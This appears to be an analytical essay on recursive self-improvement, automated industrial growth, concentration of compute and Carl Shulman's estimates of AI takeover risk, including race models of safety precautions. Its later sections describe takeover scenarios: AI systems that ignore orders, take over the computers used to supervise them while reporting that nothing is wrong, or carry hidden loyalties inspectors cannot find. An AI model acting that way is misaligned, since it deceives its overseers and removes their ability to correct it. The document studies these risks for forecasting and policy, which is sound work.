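Cunningham and colleagues measured capability on Epoch's index. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points, so with r at 1, progress accelerates if each extra point raises research effort by at least about 15 percent (1/6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear benefit for programmers. Anthropic's researchers later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a compounded gain of 9 percent a point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

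Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seemed to be strengthening. They thought the fourfold gain was probably an overestimate, so the shortfall is probably larger. But the help from each extra point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current rate. Two of them called the calculation very loose in a companion note, METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

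AI could also accelerate only part of the work. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the compute, and AI reduces the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing. The total compute needed falls by almost half, and falls no further until somebody improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI agents to robots that pick only the low-hanging fruit. This resembles Hanson's view that a big advance needs many small ones around it.

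Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, questions whether AI researchers should simply be counted. Treating them as interchangeable implies that enough first-year students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of compute. If AI can do only some tasks, the remaining tasks limit progress. If it can do more and more tasks but does no more work per unit of compute, a fixed number of chips must be spread across all of them. An intelligence explosion requires both measures to improve fast enough.

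He estimated the returns at 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for the work done per unit of compute. In Shulman's equation, an r of 1.07 would shorten an eight-month doubling only to 7.6 months. But the second estimate could be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli ran the model many times with different plausible values, 49 percent of the runs led to an explosion. Nearly half of the uncertainty came from how fast AI gets cheaper to run.

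The 49 percent doesn't account for a shortage of compute for experiments or training, because Tadepalli left both out of the model. The model also assumes that companies buy no more chips, which makes acceleration harder than it would be in practice. The result is still a useful check on Shulman. His equation still holds, but newer estimates put r so close to 1 that nobody can say with confidence whether it is above or below.

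### What the laboratories report

Companies now publish figures on how much AI contributes to their research, but the figures measure different things. The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, which said that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell 2026). GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes this as work that AI completed with only high-level supervision, and says that the share was 1 percent five months earlier. Anthropic had its own models rate the work, so the estimate depends partly on the judgment of the systems being measured.

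Automating a quarter of the work gets AI research much less than a quarter of the way to an explosion. If people still have to do the other 74 percent at their old speed, progress is at most 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. If AI can partly make up for the missing human work by doing many more of its own tasks, progress could be up to about 2.2 times as fast under Tadepalli's formula. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, which falls in this range. That would put Anthropic close to the point where Shulman thought the loop begins to matter.

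The company also reported a more dramatic-sounding figure, that each contributor was adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that this implies individual researchers are more than twice as productive. But code is only part of research, and writing more of it creates more work elsewhere. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that people reviewing the code had become the new bottleneck.

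Surveys of staff are even less reliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticized the small sample and question wording of a survey that Anthropic had used in a February 2026 risk report, and concluded that the survey's results were little evidence about the overall risk. People also find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment, METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

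The research work itself would provide better evidence. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time, according to Cunningham and colleagues, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. Choosing what to try is the kind of work that Patel thought only a few exceptional people could do. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so the company presumably finds this use of compute worthwhile.

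None of these figures shows whether each doubling of software now comes sooner than the last, as in Shulman's example. If ideas get harder to find, a company needs more research each year to keep improving at the same pace, and AI may only be doing the extra research that new employees used to do. The steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 might be an early sign of shorter doubling times, but nobody outside the company knows how much of it came from research done by AI.

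Skeptics doubt that success at measurable tasks will carry over to research as a whole. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers Cindy Wu, who argues that the hard part of building general AI is deciding what to measure. She says an AI can raise any score it is given, but somebody first has to turn a vague idea such as good judgment into a score that the AI can't cheat on. Patel replies that AI research already has such measures, including a model's loss on text it has not seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that methods invented for one purpose often work for many others, as the transformer did after researchers designed it for translation.

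OpenAI's flat loss curve before 2026 supports Wu on the first of these measures, since an AI working only to lower the loss could have missed most of those years' gains. Patel's point about general methods is stronger, because reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple programming and are now useful in many fields. Yet he also says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do his video editor's job. He expects AI research to turn out more like mathematics, and thinks that within a year of a model such as GPT-7 or GPT-8, AI could make as much progress as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

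## From software to factories: growth and who controls it

When improvements to software start to run out, Shulman expects AI to work more and more on chips, power plants, machines and factories. In 2023 he told Patel that many people can imagine programs on servers becoming very clever but have trouble seeing how the world outside would change. He argues that a shortage of workers limits how fast industry can grow, and that AI and robots would end the shortage.

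MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that capital earns only about a quarter of all income, so extra machines and buildings explain little of modern growth. In the textbook formula Y = K^(1/4) × L^(3/4), where Y is output, K is capital and L is labor, doubling capital alone raises output by 19 percent, while doubling both capital and labor doubles output. Investors can't manufacture people, but a robot is both a machine and a worker, so a factory that makes robots adds to both K and L.

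### People as the first hands

When Shulman described this step, manufacturers made only a few hundred thousand industrial robots a year, and the better ones cost about $50,000. He thought robot hands were expensive partly because firms made few of them, and that firms made few because nobody had good enough software to control them. AI could supply the software quickly, but the machines would take time to build.

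Until then, AI could direct human workers, who would wear headsets and carry smartphones that let it see, hear and explain what to do next. Shulman argued that even factory workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to change, and he used 10 percent as a rough figure for the share of work that is physical motion. If AI did the thinking, a rich country could expand its manual labor about tenfold by moving people out of offices. In poor countries, expert guidance might raise a typical worker's output five or ten times. He left out the time needed to build tools for all these workers, and some skills, such as welding, also take practice, which a headset can't replace.

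Many of these workers would build robots, and Shulman would start with the car industry. It makes over 60 million cars a year. If a car weighs 1.5 tonnes, that is enough material for a billion human-sized robots weighing 90 kilograms each. During the Second World War, American manufacturers converted civilian factories to military production within several years, without AI to plan the work.

The estimate is less convincing on price. The car industry takes in about $2 trillion a year, which comes to $2,000 for each of a billion robots. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects a humanoid robot to cost tens of thousands of dollars at car-industry volumes. At $20,000 each, a billion robots would cost $20 trillion, roughly a fifth of world output in 2023. Shulman acknowledged that good robots cost more per kilogram than cars, but expected AI to eliminate most of the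 labor cost. The figure of a billion is best understood as an estimate of how much machinery the industry can physically produce.

He then imagined a robot industry ten times as large, making ten billion robots a year and taking up about a third of today's economy. Once there are about as many robots as people and they work around the clock, production no longer depends much on human manual labor. The robots can then build factories that make more robots.

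### How soon a machine pays for itself

Shulman estimated how fast this could go by asking how long a machine takes to produce work worth its price. In a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he used Nvidia's H100 computer chip as an example. The chip cost about $30,000 and, by his estimate, performed about as many operations per second as a human brain, though it had less memory. If AI on that chip can do work worth $100 an hour, it covers the chip's price in 300 hours, or twelve and a half days of continuous operation.

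Chip prices would rise if chipmakers tried to expand very quickly. TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned about $100 billion of plant and equipment. It normally recovers the cost of a factory over many years, but a company that wanted to double its capacity every year would have to recover most of that cost in the first year. Even if chips cost ten times as much, each would pay for itself in 3,000 hours, or about four months.

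This assumes that the software is good enough for one chip to replace one highly paid professional. The wage would also fall as chips multiplied, because at $100 an hour, ten million of them working every hour of the year would cost employers nearly $9 trillion. The short payback time is therefore better evidence that investors would rush to build chips than that the economy could double in two weeks.

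A robot takes longer to pay for itself. Shulman supposed that a $50,000 robot working around the clock could match a top factory worker and produce a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of goods a year. At $300,000 a year, it would pay for itself in two months. In Binder's similar example, a $30,000 robot that replaces labor costing $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working around the clock.

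### How soon everything doubles

For the whole industrial system to double, robots have to make more robots and also the factories, power supply and raw materials that those robots depend on. Faster doubling raises the factory cost per robot. Suppose a factory costs $10 billion and makes a million robots a year. Spread over ten years of output, the factory adds $1,000 to the cost of each robot. If the system doubles every year, the first year's output matters most, and charging the whole factory to that year adds $10,000 per robot. This is why Shulman multiplied capital costs by about ten.

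He weighed this against the savings from eliminating human labor, producing on a huge scale, improving the designs and having expert AI supervise every step. He thought these savings could also reach a factor of ten or more, so a $50,000 robot would take about $5,000 worth of resources to make under today's conditions. The two effects roughly cancel, and the robot again repays its cost in months. He concluded that the number of robots would at first double in less than a year, and later every few months.

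Both factors of ten are guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. If the robot's full cost rises tenfold and the savings are only threefold, the robot costs about $167,000 and takes almost seven months to earn that back. With no savings, it costs $500,000 and takes 20 months.

Shulman checked energy separately. In sunny places, the most economical solar panels take about eight months to generate the energy used to make them. Panels cost about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s and about $1 in 2024. He thought that if the energy needed to make them fell by another factor of ten, the energy supply could double in about a month, even though the panel factories would also use a lot of energy.

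In 2008 Yudkowsky expected an AI to move quickly to molecular nanotechnology, but Shulman avoided relying on that technology. He thought it was probably possible, but that ordinary robots led to many of the same conclusions. In 2024 he thought it more likely than not that a transition of this general kind would begin within 20 years.

### The overlap with Hanson's forecast

Hanson's growth modes implied an economy that doubles about every two weeks, or every five weeks to seven months if one starts from recent world growth. Shulman's doubling times, from under a year to about a month, overlap with Hanson's slower estimate.

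Hanson and Shulman reached these figures by different methods, but in both accounts growth speeds up because investment can produce workers, whether as ems or as AI with robots. Readers can check Shulman's estimates against the price of a robot or the energy used to make a solar panel, but they can't tell from Hanson's historical data which machine would hold growth back.

### Why growth has not sped up yet

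Most economists reject forecasts of explosive growth, which forecasters often define as 30 percent a year or more. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours raised their objections, and some of his own, when he interviewed Shulman. He asked why, if a transformation is near, growth has been flat or falling for 50 years while computers have improved enormously.

Shulman answered that computers could do only a few of the economy's tasks. Each doubling of computing mostly gave the world more arithmetic and raised the computer industry's revenue by only about 15 percent, whereas doubling a country's population adds every kind of worker and eventually doubles output. He expects a doubling of computing to come closer to doubling revenue as AI learns to replace people. The quantity of computing was also small until recently. Ten million H100s, each comparable to one brain, would add about 0.1 percent to the processing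 power of eight billion people.

His reply offers a way to test the forecast before GDP changes. If he is right, each doubling of compute should bring in more revenue than the last. Revenue here should mean what customers pay for AI's work, because investors can keep chip sales growing for years before that work earns anything.

### Industries that stay slow

Economists most often cite the Baumol effect, arguing that the parts of the economy that AI can't improve will hold back the rest. Shulman found that many who raised it assumed AI couldn't do some job, such as management or marketing. If AI can learn any occupation that people can learn, those jobs are not exceptions. He thought economists had also become wary after generations of warning the public against exaggerated fears of automation.

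He accepted that a few things would stay scarce, since there is only one original *Mona Lisa*. But they would prevent growth only if people cared about almost nothing else. Farming once made up most of the economy, and people became far richer as it was mechanized and its share shrank. Some parents may insist on a human nanny, but when incomes are equal, they would have to work about an hour to pay for each hour of care. He doubted that many would look after someone else's child all day to pay for worse care than a robot's.

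Binder gives a simple measure of how much a few remaining human tasks would limit growth. If machines can do 19 out of 20 tasks, people can all move to the last one, so output can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers. This assumes that people can switch tasks easily, which is more plausible if the last task is packing boxes than if it is surgery.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines physical tasks that the economy can't do without. If compute is limited, human labor can remain necessary just because some of these tasks are very expensive to automate. If compute grows without limit, human labor remains necessary only if at least one of these tasks is impossible to automate. The objection is therefore strongest for the early years, when compute is scarce.

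*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) predicts more explosive growth by letting the range of automated tasks expand. Machines may still need people to work beside them at any given moment, but they take over more tasks as data and capital accumulate. Growth stays finite if only one of the two accumulates, but if both do, output can become infinite in a finite time. Since physical output can't be infinite, the result means only that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

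Wiblin also asked whether extra intelligence might bring rapidly diminishing benefits. Shulman agreed that it would in some fields. For example, even an economy a trillion times larger might extend local storm forecasts by only a week or so. But his argument requires only that AI match the best human workers and then be copied, which would be enough to multiply factories and power plants.

### Physical limits

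Wiblin pointed out that larger organisms usually reproduce more slowly. Some bacteria powered by sunlight can double in half a day, but human populations grow by at most about 4 percent a year, and a modern economy is more complicated than either. Shulman replied that large animals spend much of their time finding food, and humans also spend it learning. Farm chickens with unlimited food grow very large in six weeks, and a new computer can receive a fully trained AI as a file. These examples show that something large can reproduce quickly, but a chip factory needs thousands of specialized parts, far more than the feed and few other things a chicken needs.

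Chip factories take years to build, but Shulman thought that TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, could expand much faster than they do. They expand slowly because companies that build too much can go bankrupt when demand falls, and new employees take time to train. AI could supply the needed skills, and very high returns would make the investment less risky.

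He also mentioned companies such as Tesla and Amazon that had grown by 30 to 50 percent a year. Wiblin objected that a company can hire trained people and buy equipment from the rest of the economy, which the whole economy can't do. Shulman answered that these companies also had to build new factories and warehouses, and that Tesla had come to account for a large part of the world's demand for its type of battery. His answer doesn't fully meet Wiblin's objection, because even a fast-growing carmaker relies on mines, roads and power stations that others built over decades.

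Some steps take just as long with more workers. A crystal may need a fixed number of days to grow, or a scientific experiment may take years. Shulman thought it reasonable to look for a limit on growth in such steps, but he had found none that would stop fast growth. He thought that simulations and thousands of parallel experiments would avoid much of the waiting.

Sunlight and heat set more distant limits. By Shulman's figures, about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, while humanity uses about 10¹³. Capturing 5 percent of that sunlight would provide a thousand times as much energy as we use now, or over a million watts per person. That could power 50,000 computers per person if they were as efficient as the brain, which runs on 20 watts. Beyond some point, waste heat would make the earth too hot, and industry would have to move into space. But a thousandfold increase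 is only ten doublings, so even very fast growth on earth would be brief, lasting ten years at one doubling a year or ten months at one a month.

### Regulation

Rich countries already restrict the building of homes and power plants, so governments might restrict robot factories too. Shulman replies that one willing country would be enough to start the process. The United Arab Emirates, for example, could allow the factories and become a hundred times richer, and other countries would then feel pressure to follow.

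He contrasted this with nuclear power. France built many reactors and got cheap, clean electricity, but it couldn't supply the whole world, and no country lost a war because it had too few reactors. A country that refuses AI and robots, however, might become militarily helpless. To stop the growth, all the great powers would have to agree and enforce the agreement.

This reply underestimates how much a country depends on its suppliers. A willing government still needs advanced chips, and Shulman notes that Dutch machines are essential for making them and that American export controls rely on Dutch cooperation. A few governments could therefore slow the process at the start without persuading everyone. Their control would weaken once factories in other countries could make their own chips.

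Shulman thought a slowdown was possible and might be wise. If the economy doubled every month, a single term of office would be like one election for the whole industrial revolution, with the prime minister of 1800 still in power today. Countries that trusted one another might settle for doubling every year. But he doubted they would give up most of the growth, especially if voters knew it would soon bring cures for deadly diseases.

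### A calculation from American industry

Binder used a different method to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow. He combined the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, with figures for the equipment and buildings each industry owns. John von Neumann had shown how to calculate the fastest rate at which such a system can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

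Suppose an industry's machines and buildings are worth $100 and, after repairs, produce $70 worth of new ones a year. If each new machine starts work immediately, the industry doubles in about a year. Binder found that an automated economy using American production methods from 2017 would double at roughly that speed, and would still double in well under two years with construction delays included.

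Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of its output and use most of the rest to replace what wears out. It also lacks the workers to run extra factories. Binder estimated that an automated economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested half its output. Using solar, nuclear power and batteries instead of fossil fuels would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one. Raw materials mattered less, because mining makes up only about 1 percent of output.

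Binder assumed no new technology, so his result doesn't depend on the tenfold savings Shulman hopes for. Binder works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which Shulman advised, so their agreement may not be fully independent. But his figures come from government surveys, and anyone can repeat the calculation, which supports a doubling time of a year or two. Shulman's shorter doubling times require large improvements in production that nobody has shown to be possible.

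Growth would also start out slower than its eventual rate, because hardly any automated factories exist. In Binder's simulations, overall output took several years to double. Electricity generation doubled in about four years and again in another two, and robot production rose within a few years to tens of millions a year, far below a billion. Prices of physical goods would initially rise as investors competed for machinery and construction workers, and factories might employ more people for a while.

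Binder forecasts physical production rather than GDP, as do MacAskill and Moorhouse. If robots made houses and machines almost free, GDP might reflect only part of the increase in production. Economists who forecast modest GDP growth could then be partly right even during an enormous industrial expansion.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss even faster growth, with doubling times of about a week. They describe three phases: AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines reproduce themselves, and finally manufacturers place individual atoms precisely. The first two closely match Shulman's sequence, but the third is the kind of technology he preferred not to rely on.

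### Robot production in 2026

Humanoid robots are still a tiny industry, and the counts differ. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) puts worldwide shipments at more than 22,000 for the first half of 2026. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put shipments from China alone at more than 40,000 in the same period. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a humanoid robot. The official also said that China shipped 97 percent of the world total, close to the share in *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (TechNode, 2026).

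Humanoid robot production is rising fast. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites a Counterpoint Research estimate of more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter, up from a quarterly average of about 11,000 in the first half of the year. At 16,000 a quarter, yearly output would have to double almost 14 times to reach a billion. Even if it doubled every year, that would take until about 2040, so Shulman's scenario requires a much faster conversion of existing factories. Tesla has begun one small conversion in Fremont, California, where it is preparing a former car plant to make its Optimus robot.

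Humanoid robot prices are lower than Shulman assumed for industrial robots. Binder reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500 and that Tesla reportedly hopes to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. But a cheap robot shortens the payback time only if it can do a worker's job. Theme parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, and robots that entertain visitors don't help produce more robots. Liao describes the robots in Chinese factories as working on trial lines.

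### Why compute might gather in one place

In Shulman's account, firms in almost every industry could benefit from AI while a few organizations controlled it. He told Patel that a large fraction of the world's compute would probably go into one AI effort. If a project with twice as much compute can do research twice as fast, combining two projects is more productive than letting them make the same discoveries separately. A small company that finds a better algorithm would also gain more by running it on someone else's computers, with a hundred times the compute, than on its own. Shulman imagined the effort being run by a very large company or a consortium, such as Google and Amazon together, probably under government supervision and perhaps with government money.

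Hanson expects innovation to come from too many places for one team to get far ahead. The project Shulman describes would still trade with the rest of the economy, but it would do most of the AI research itself and could choose whom to supply. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI pulls ahead because it improves its own thinking and can't easily trade the improvements, while in Shulman's, improvements are so valuable to share that developers have reason to combine. Yudkowsky's AI might start in a basement, but Shulman's project would need so much equipment that governments and competitors could see it coming.

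The case for combining is weaker if research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute. If its speed rises with the square root of compute, for example, two equal projects that merged would work only 1.4 times as fast as either did alone, and their owners might prefer to keep control. Rivals would also have to agree on who would command the result, which may be harder than agreeing to share chips. Government pressure could overcome these obstacles, but probably only within one country or a close alliance.

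### Who has the compute

Ownership of AI compute is already concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had the most, largely because the estimate includes the chips Google designs for itself as well as those it buys.

Control over how the compute is used is more divided. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest serves other customers and purposes. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computers. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, even though it is one of Google's main competitors.

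This arrangement resembles Hanson's trading economy more than Shulman's single project, since the leading companies depend on one another and none has most of the compute. But Shulman was describing what would happen once AI could do the research, when compute would be worth much more to the leader. Google might then stop renting chips to competitors and use them itself. Epoch AI also expects the leading developers' share of total compute to rise, perhaps greatly, within a few years. After that, they could no longer take compute from other uses, so their growth would depend on how fast factories could make new chips.

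### Leads between countries

A short lead matters more when growth is fast. Suppose two countries have identical economies, except that one starts its automated expansion a year before the other. After both have started, the leader's economy is larger by these factors:

| Doubling time | Advantage from a one-year lead |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 2 times |
| 6 months | 4 times |
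| 3 months | 16 times |
| 1 month | 4,096 times |

At Binder's speeds, a one-year lead gives an important but not overwhelming advantage. At Shulman's fastest speed, he told 80,000 Hours, the leader might be able to disarm its rivals without suffering serious losses. It could also send robots to claim resources that no country owns, in the oceans and in space. A rival that later obtained the same technology might still remain permanently smaller, because little would be left to claim.

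Shulman therefore wants countries to make agreements before anyone gets far ahead. The Netherlands supplies essential chipmaking machines, so he thinks it should seek a guaranteed share of the benefits and a promise that America will not seize unclaimed resources alone. He also thinks it should develop enough expertise to check how the leading AI systems behave. He concedes that inspectors might not be able to find a hidden loyalty in a finished model. In that case, several countries could build the model together or each train their own copy from a shared recipe.

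He worries less about poverty. If output rises a hundredfold and governments keep redistributing the same share, people without jobs could still become far richer than they are today, but only if they have some political influence. A dictator with robot soldiers and factories no longer needs citizens to fight, work or pay taxes. Binder makes the same point, comparing such a country to one whose rulers live on oil money and can ignore the population.

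American companies currently own most of the compute, while Chinese companies make 97 percent of humanoid robots. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether an authoritarian state might lose the race to human-level AI but still win the race to build an automated economy. That would be easier if the AI leader sold access to its models or if others could copy them within months. China's share of the robot market is weak evidence about who would win, because the market is only tens of thousands of robots. The capacity to make cars, chips and electricity would be a better guide to who could produce a billion robots.

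## Shulman's estimates of catastrophic risk

Shulman worries that governments afraid of falling behind will build automated armies within months, and that one day the machines will ignore an order. People might have lost control long before then without noticing, because AI systems that had taken over the computers used to supervise them could keep reporting that nothing was wrong. He thinks humanity will probably avoid this, but he puts the risk far higher than most experts do.

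### From 10 percent to one in four

Shulman told Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* that in the 2000s he might have put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at 10 percent. By 2023 he put it at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. The 10 percent figure is his recollection some fifteen years later, not a forecast he published at the time.

He attributed the rise mainly to lost time. In the 2000s he had hoped people would have another 40 or 50 years to build movements and prepare. Some things had gone better than he feared. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, had left Google to speak freely about the danger, so governments would not hear every expert telling them not to worry. But a government that notices a risk may still be unable to judge whether a safety method works. Shulman also said that only a few hundred people were working to prevent an AI catastrophe, while tens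 of thousands were making AI more capable.

Shulman defines a takeover as AI systems overthrowing the world's governments, by force or trickery, and making the future much worse than it would have been. He told Patel that there was "a big chance that we're all killed in the process" but did not give a number for that chance. If everyone died in half of all takeovers, for example, his figures would imply a 10 to 12.5 percent chance of extinction from a takeover.

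Shulman's definition of takeover excludes peaceful changes, such as people deciding that AIs deserve rights and sharing society with them, or a future population made up mostly of brain emulations or genetically altered humans. He thinks a just society of humans and AIs is a good goal. The definition also excludes disasters in which AI obeys the wrong people, such as a dictator, so the total chance that AI permanently ruins the future must be higher than his takeover figure.

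Shulman said less about his own estimate in two other interviews. In 2021 he argued that preventing human extinction passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. American agencies will spend up to $4 million to save a life, which values the whole US population at about $1,300 trillion. If the chance of extinction this century is one in six, cutting that risk by a hundredth is worth about $2.2 trillion to the United States. The one-in-six figure comes from the philosopher Toby Ord and covers all causes of extinction. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman gave no percentage, but he thought it more likely than not that things would turn out quite well, with no disaster that kills off humanity and probably no permanent global totalitarianism. That judgment covers more than AI takeover, so it doesn't show that he had changed his mind since 2023.

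Shulman told Patel that his views were contrarian. In a survey of AI researchers that he cited, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction, though close to half gave around 10 percent. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of an AI disaster at a few percent or less.

### Forecasts of different events

People often line up such figures as if they answered one question, but they measure different events.

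| Forecaster | Figure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman, 2023 | 20–25% | AI seizes control by force or trickery; some or all people may survive |
| Yudkowsky, as Shulman reported in 2023 | 95–98% or more | People die in an AI takeover |
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | AI takes over |
| Christiano, 2023 | 20% | Most people die within ten years of AI that makes human labor obsolete |
| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same ten years |
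| Hanson, 2008 | below 1% | One hand-coded AI goes suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful |

Yudkowsky's 95 percent is the chance of being killed, while Shulman's 25 percent also includes takeovers that people survive. They therefore disagree about the chance of being killed by more than the difference between the two figures.

Christiano's 22 percent is almost the same as Shulman's figure. He divided it into 15 percent for AI that people build and 7 percent for smarter AI that those systems go on to build. He expected nearly all of the takeover risk to fall within ten years of powerful AI, so roughly half of his 46 percent must come from risks that a takeover figure leaves out. Christiano described all these numbers as guesses that changed from day to day. He had learned some of his arguments from Shulman, so the two estimates aren't independent.

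Hanson's 2008 figure is for a much narrower event, foom. He still thinks foom is very unlikely because several separate conditions would all have to hold. If there were four independent conditions, each with a 30 percent chance, the chance of all four holding would be less than 1 percent.

Shulman's scenario requires fewer coincidences, because a large project could improve its AI by ordinary research methods in full view of its owners. The conditions also aren't independent, since whatever keeps the owners from seeing an AI's real aims makes it harder for them to stop it. Hanson still expects unfamiliar artificial minds to rule eventually, but Shulman wouldn't call it a takeover either if they came to power peacefully.

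### How a race makes disaster more likely

AI companies might knowingly take a large risk if they expect their competitors to do the same. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

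Each team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities vary at random between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skipping precautions.

Suppose that two teams have an enmity of 1, that μ is also 1, and that neither team knows how capable either of them is. If both take full precautions, each has a 50 percent chance of winning and there is no disaster. If one team lowers its safety level to 0.8, its chance of winning rises to 68 percent. Its AI then works only 80 percent of the time, but its chance of ending up with a working AI is still 54 percent, which is better than 50. The other team has the same incentive. They go on cutting precautions until neither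 can gain by cutting more, at

s = μ / (e × n)

where n is the number of teams. (If the formula gives more than 1, everyone takes full precautions.) Here s is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Each team's chance of ending up with its own working AI has fallen to 25 percent, half of what it was when both were careful.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

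| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger completely if they know nothing about capabilities. Knowledge of capabilities makes every case in the table more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public and enmity is 1, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, so its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up. If two teams' capabilities are random numbers from 0 to 1, that lead averages one third, so the average risk is two thirds.

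These percentages are not reliable forecasts, because nobody has measured enmity between real AI companies or how much speed they gain by cutting a precaution. The model also assumes that each team knows exactly how much danger it is creating, whereas real developers disagree about that. The model is more useful for comparing situations. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that he would most like an international agreement on the pace of development. His second choice was a race whose leader was far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety instead of two, and he considered a very close contest between companies the worst case. This ranking matches the model with public capabilities, in which a team with a bigger lead takes more precautions.

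The finding about knowledge depends on each team choosing only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two firms that can speed up or stop at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the best AI is ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high enough, the leader does better to stop until safety research or its rival catches up. At risk levels in between, either pattern can last, so a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

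In this model, hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival finds out and responds. The newer model is more realistic in this respect, since real companies repeatedly adjust their plans to each other. It also provides a reason to publish evidence of danger, because firms that understand a high risk may slow down in their own interest. But Fudenberg and Koh found that racing could persist even when safety research moved almost as fast as AI development.

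Competition between countries could have the same effect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites *Racing to the Precipice*, argues that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Economists now treat the basic problem as familiar and are trying to measure it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three reasons why firms move too fast: they care less about the distant future, they ignore the harm their risks do to others, and they want to win.

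### Two chances to avoid a takeover

Patel was surprised that someone who could describe a takeover so concretely wasn't more pessimistic. Shulman answered that people have two chances to prevent one. Largely through their own work, they may develop AI with good enough motives before AI automates research. If that fails, AI systems they don't fully trust may still help them solve the remaining problems before those systems can seize control. Patel took the chance of no takeover to be 75 percent and asked how much of it came from each. Shulman said the two contributed broadly similar amounts.

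If the shares were exactly equal, the advance work would succeed 37.5 percent of the time, and the late rescue would have to succeed in 60 percent of the remaining cases. If the late rescue never worked, the chance of a takeover would be 62.5 percent rather than 25. Much of Shulman's relative optimism therefore depends on a few months that he called "genuinely terrifying". The chance of a takeover would be 95 percent if each of the two steps succeeded only about 2.5 percent of the time.

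### Training early systems

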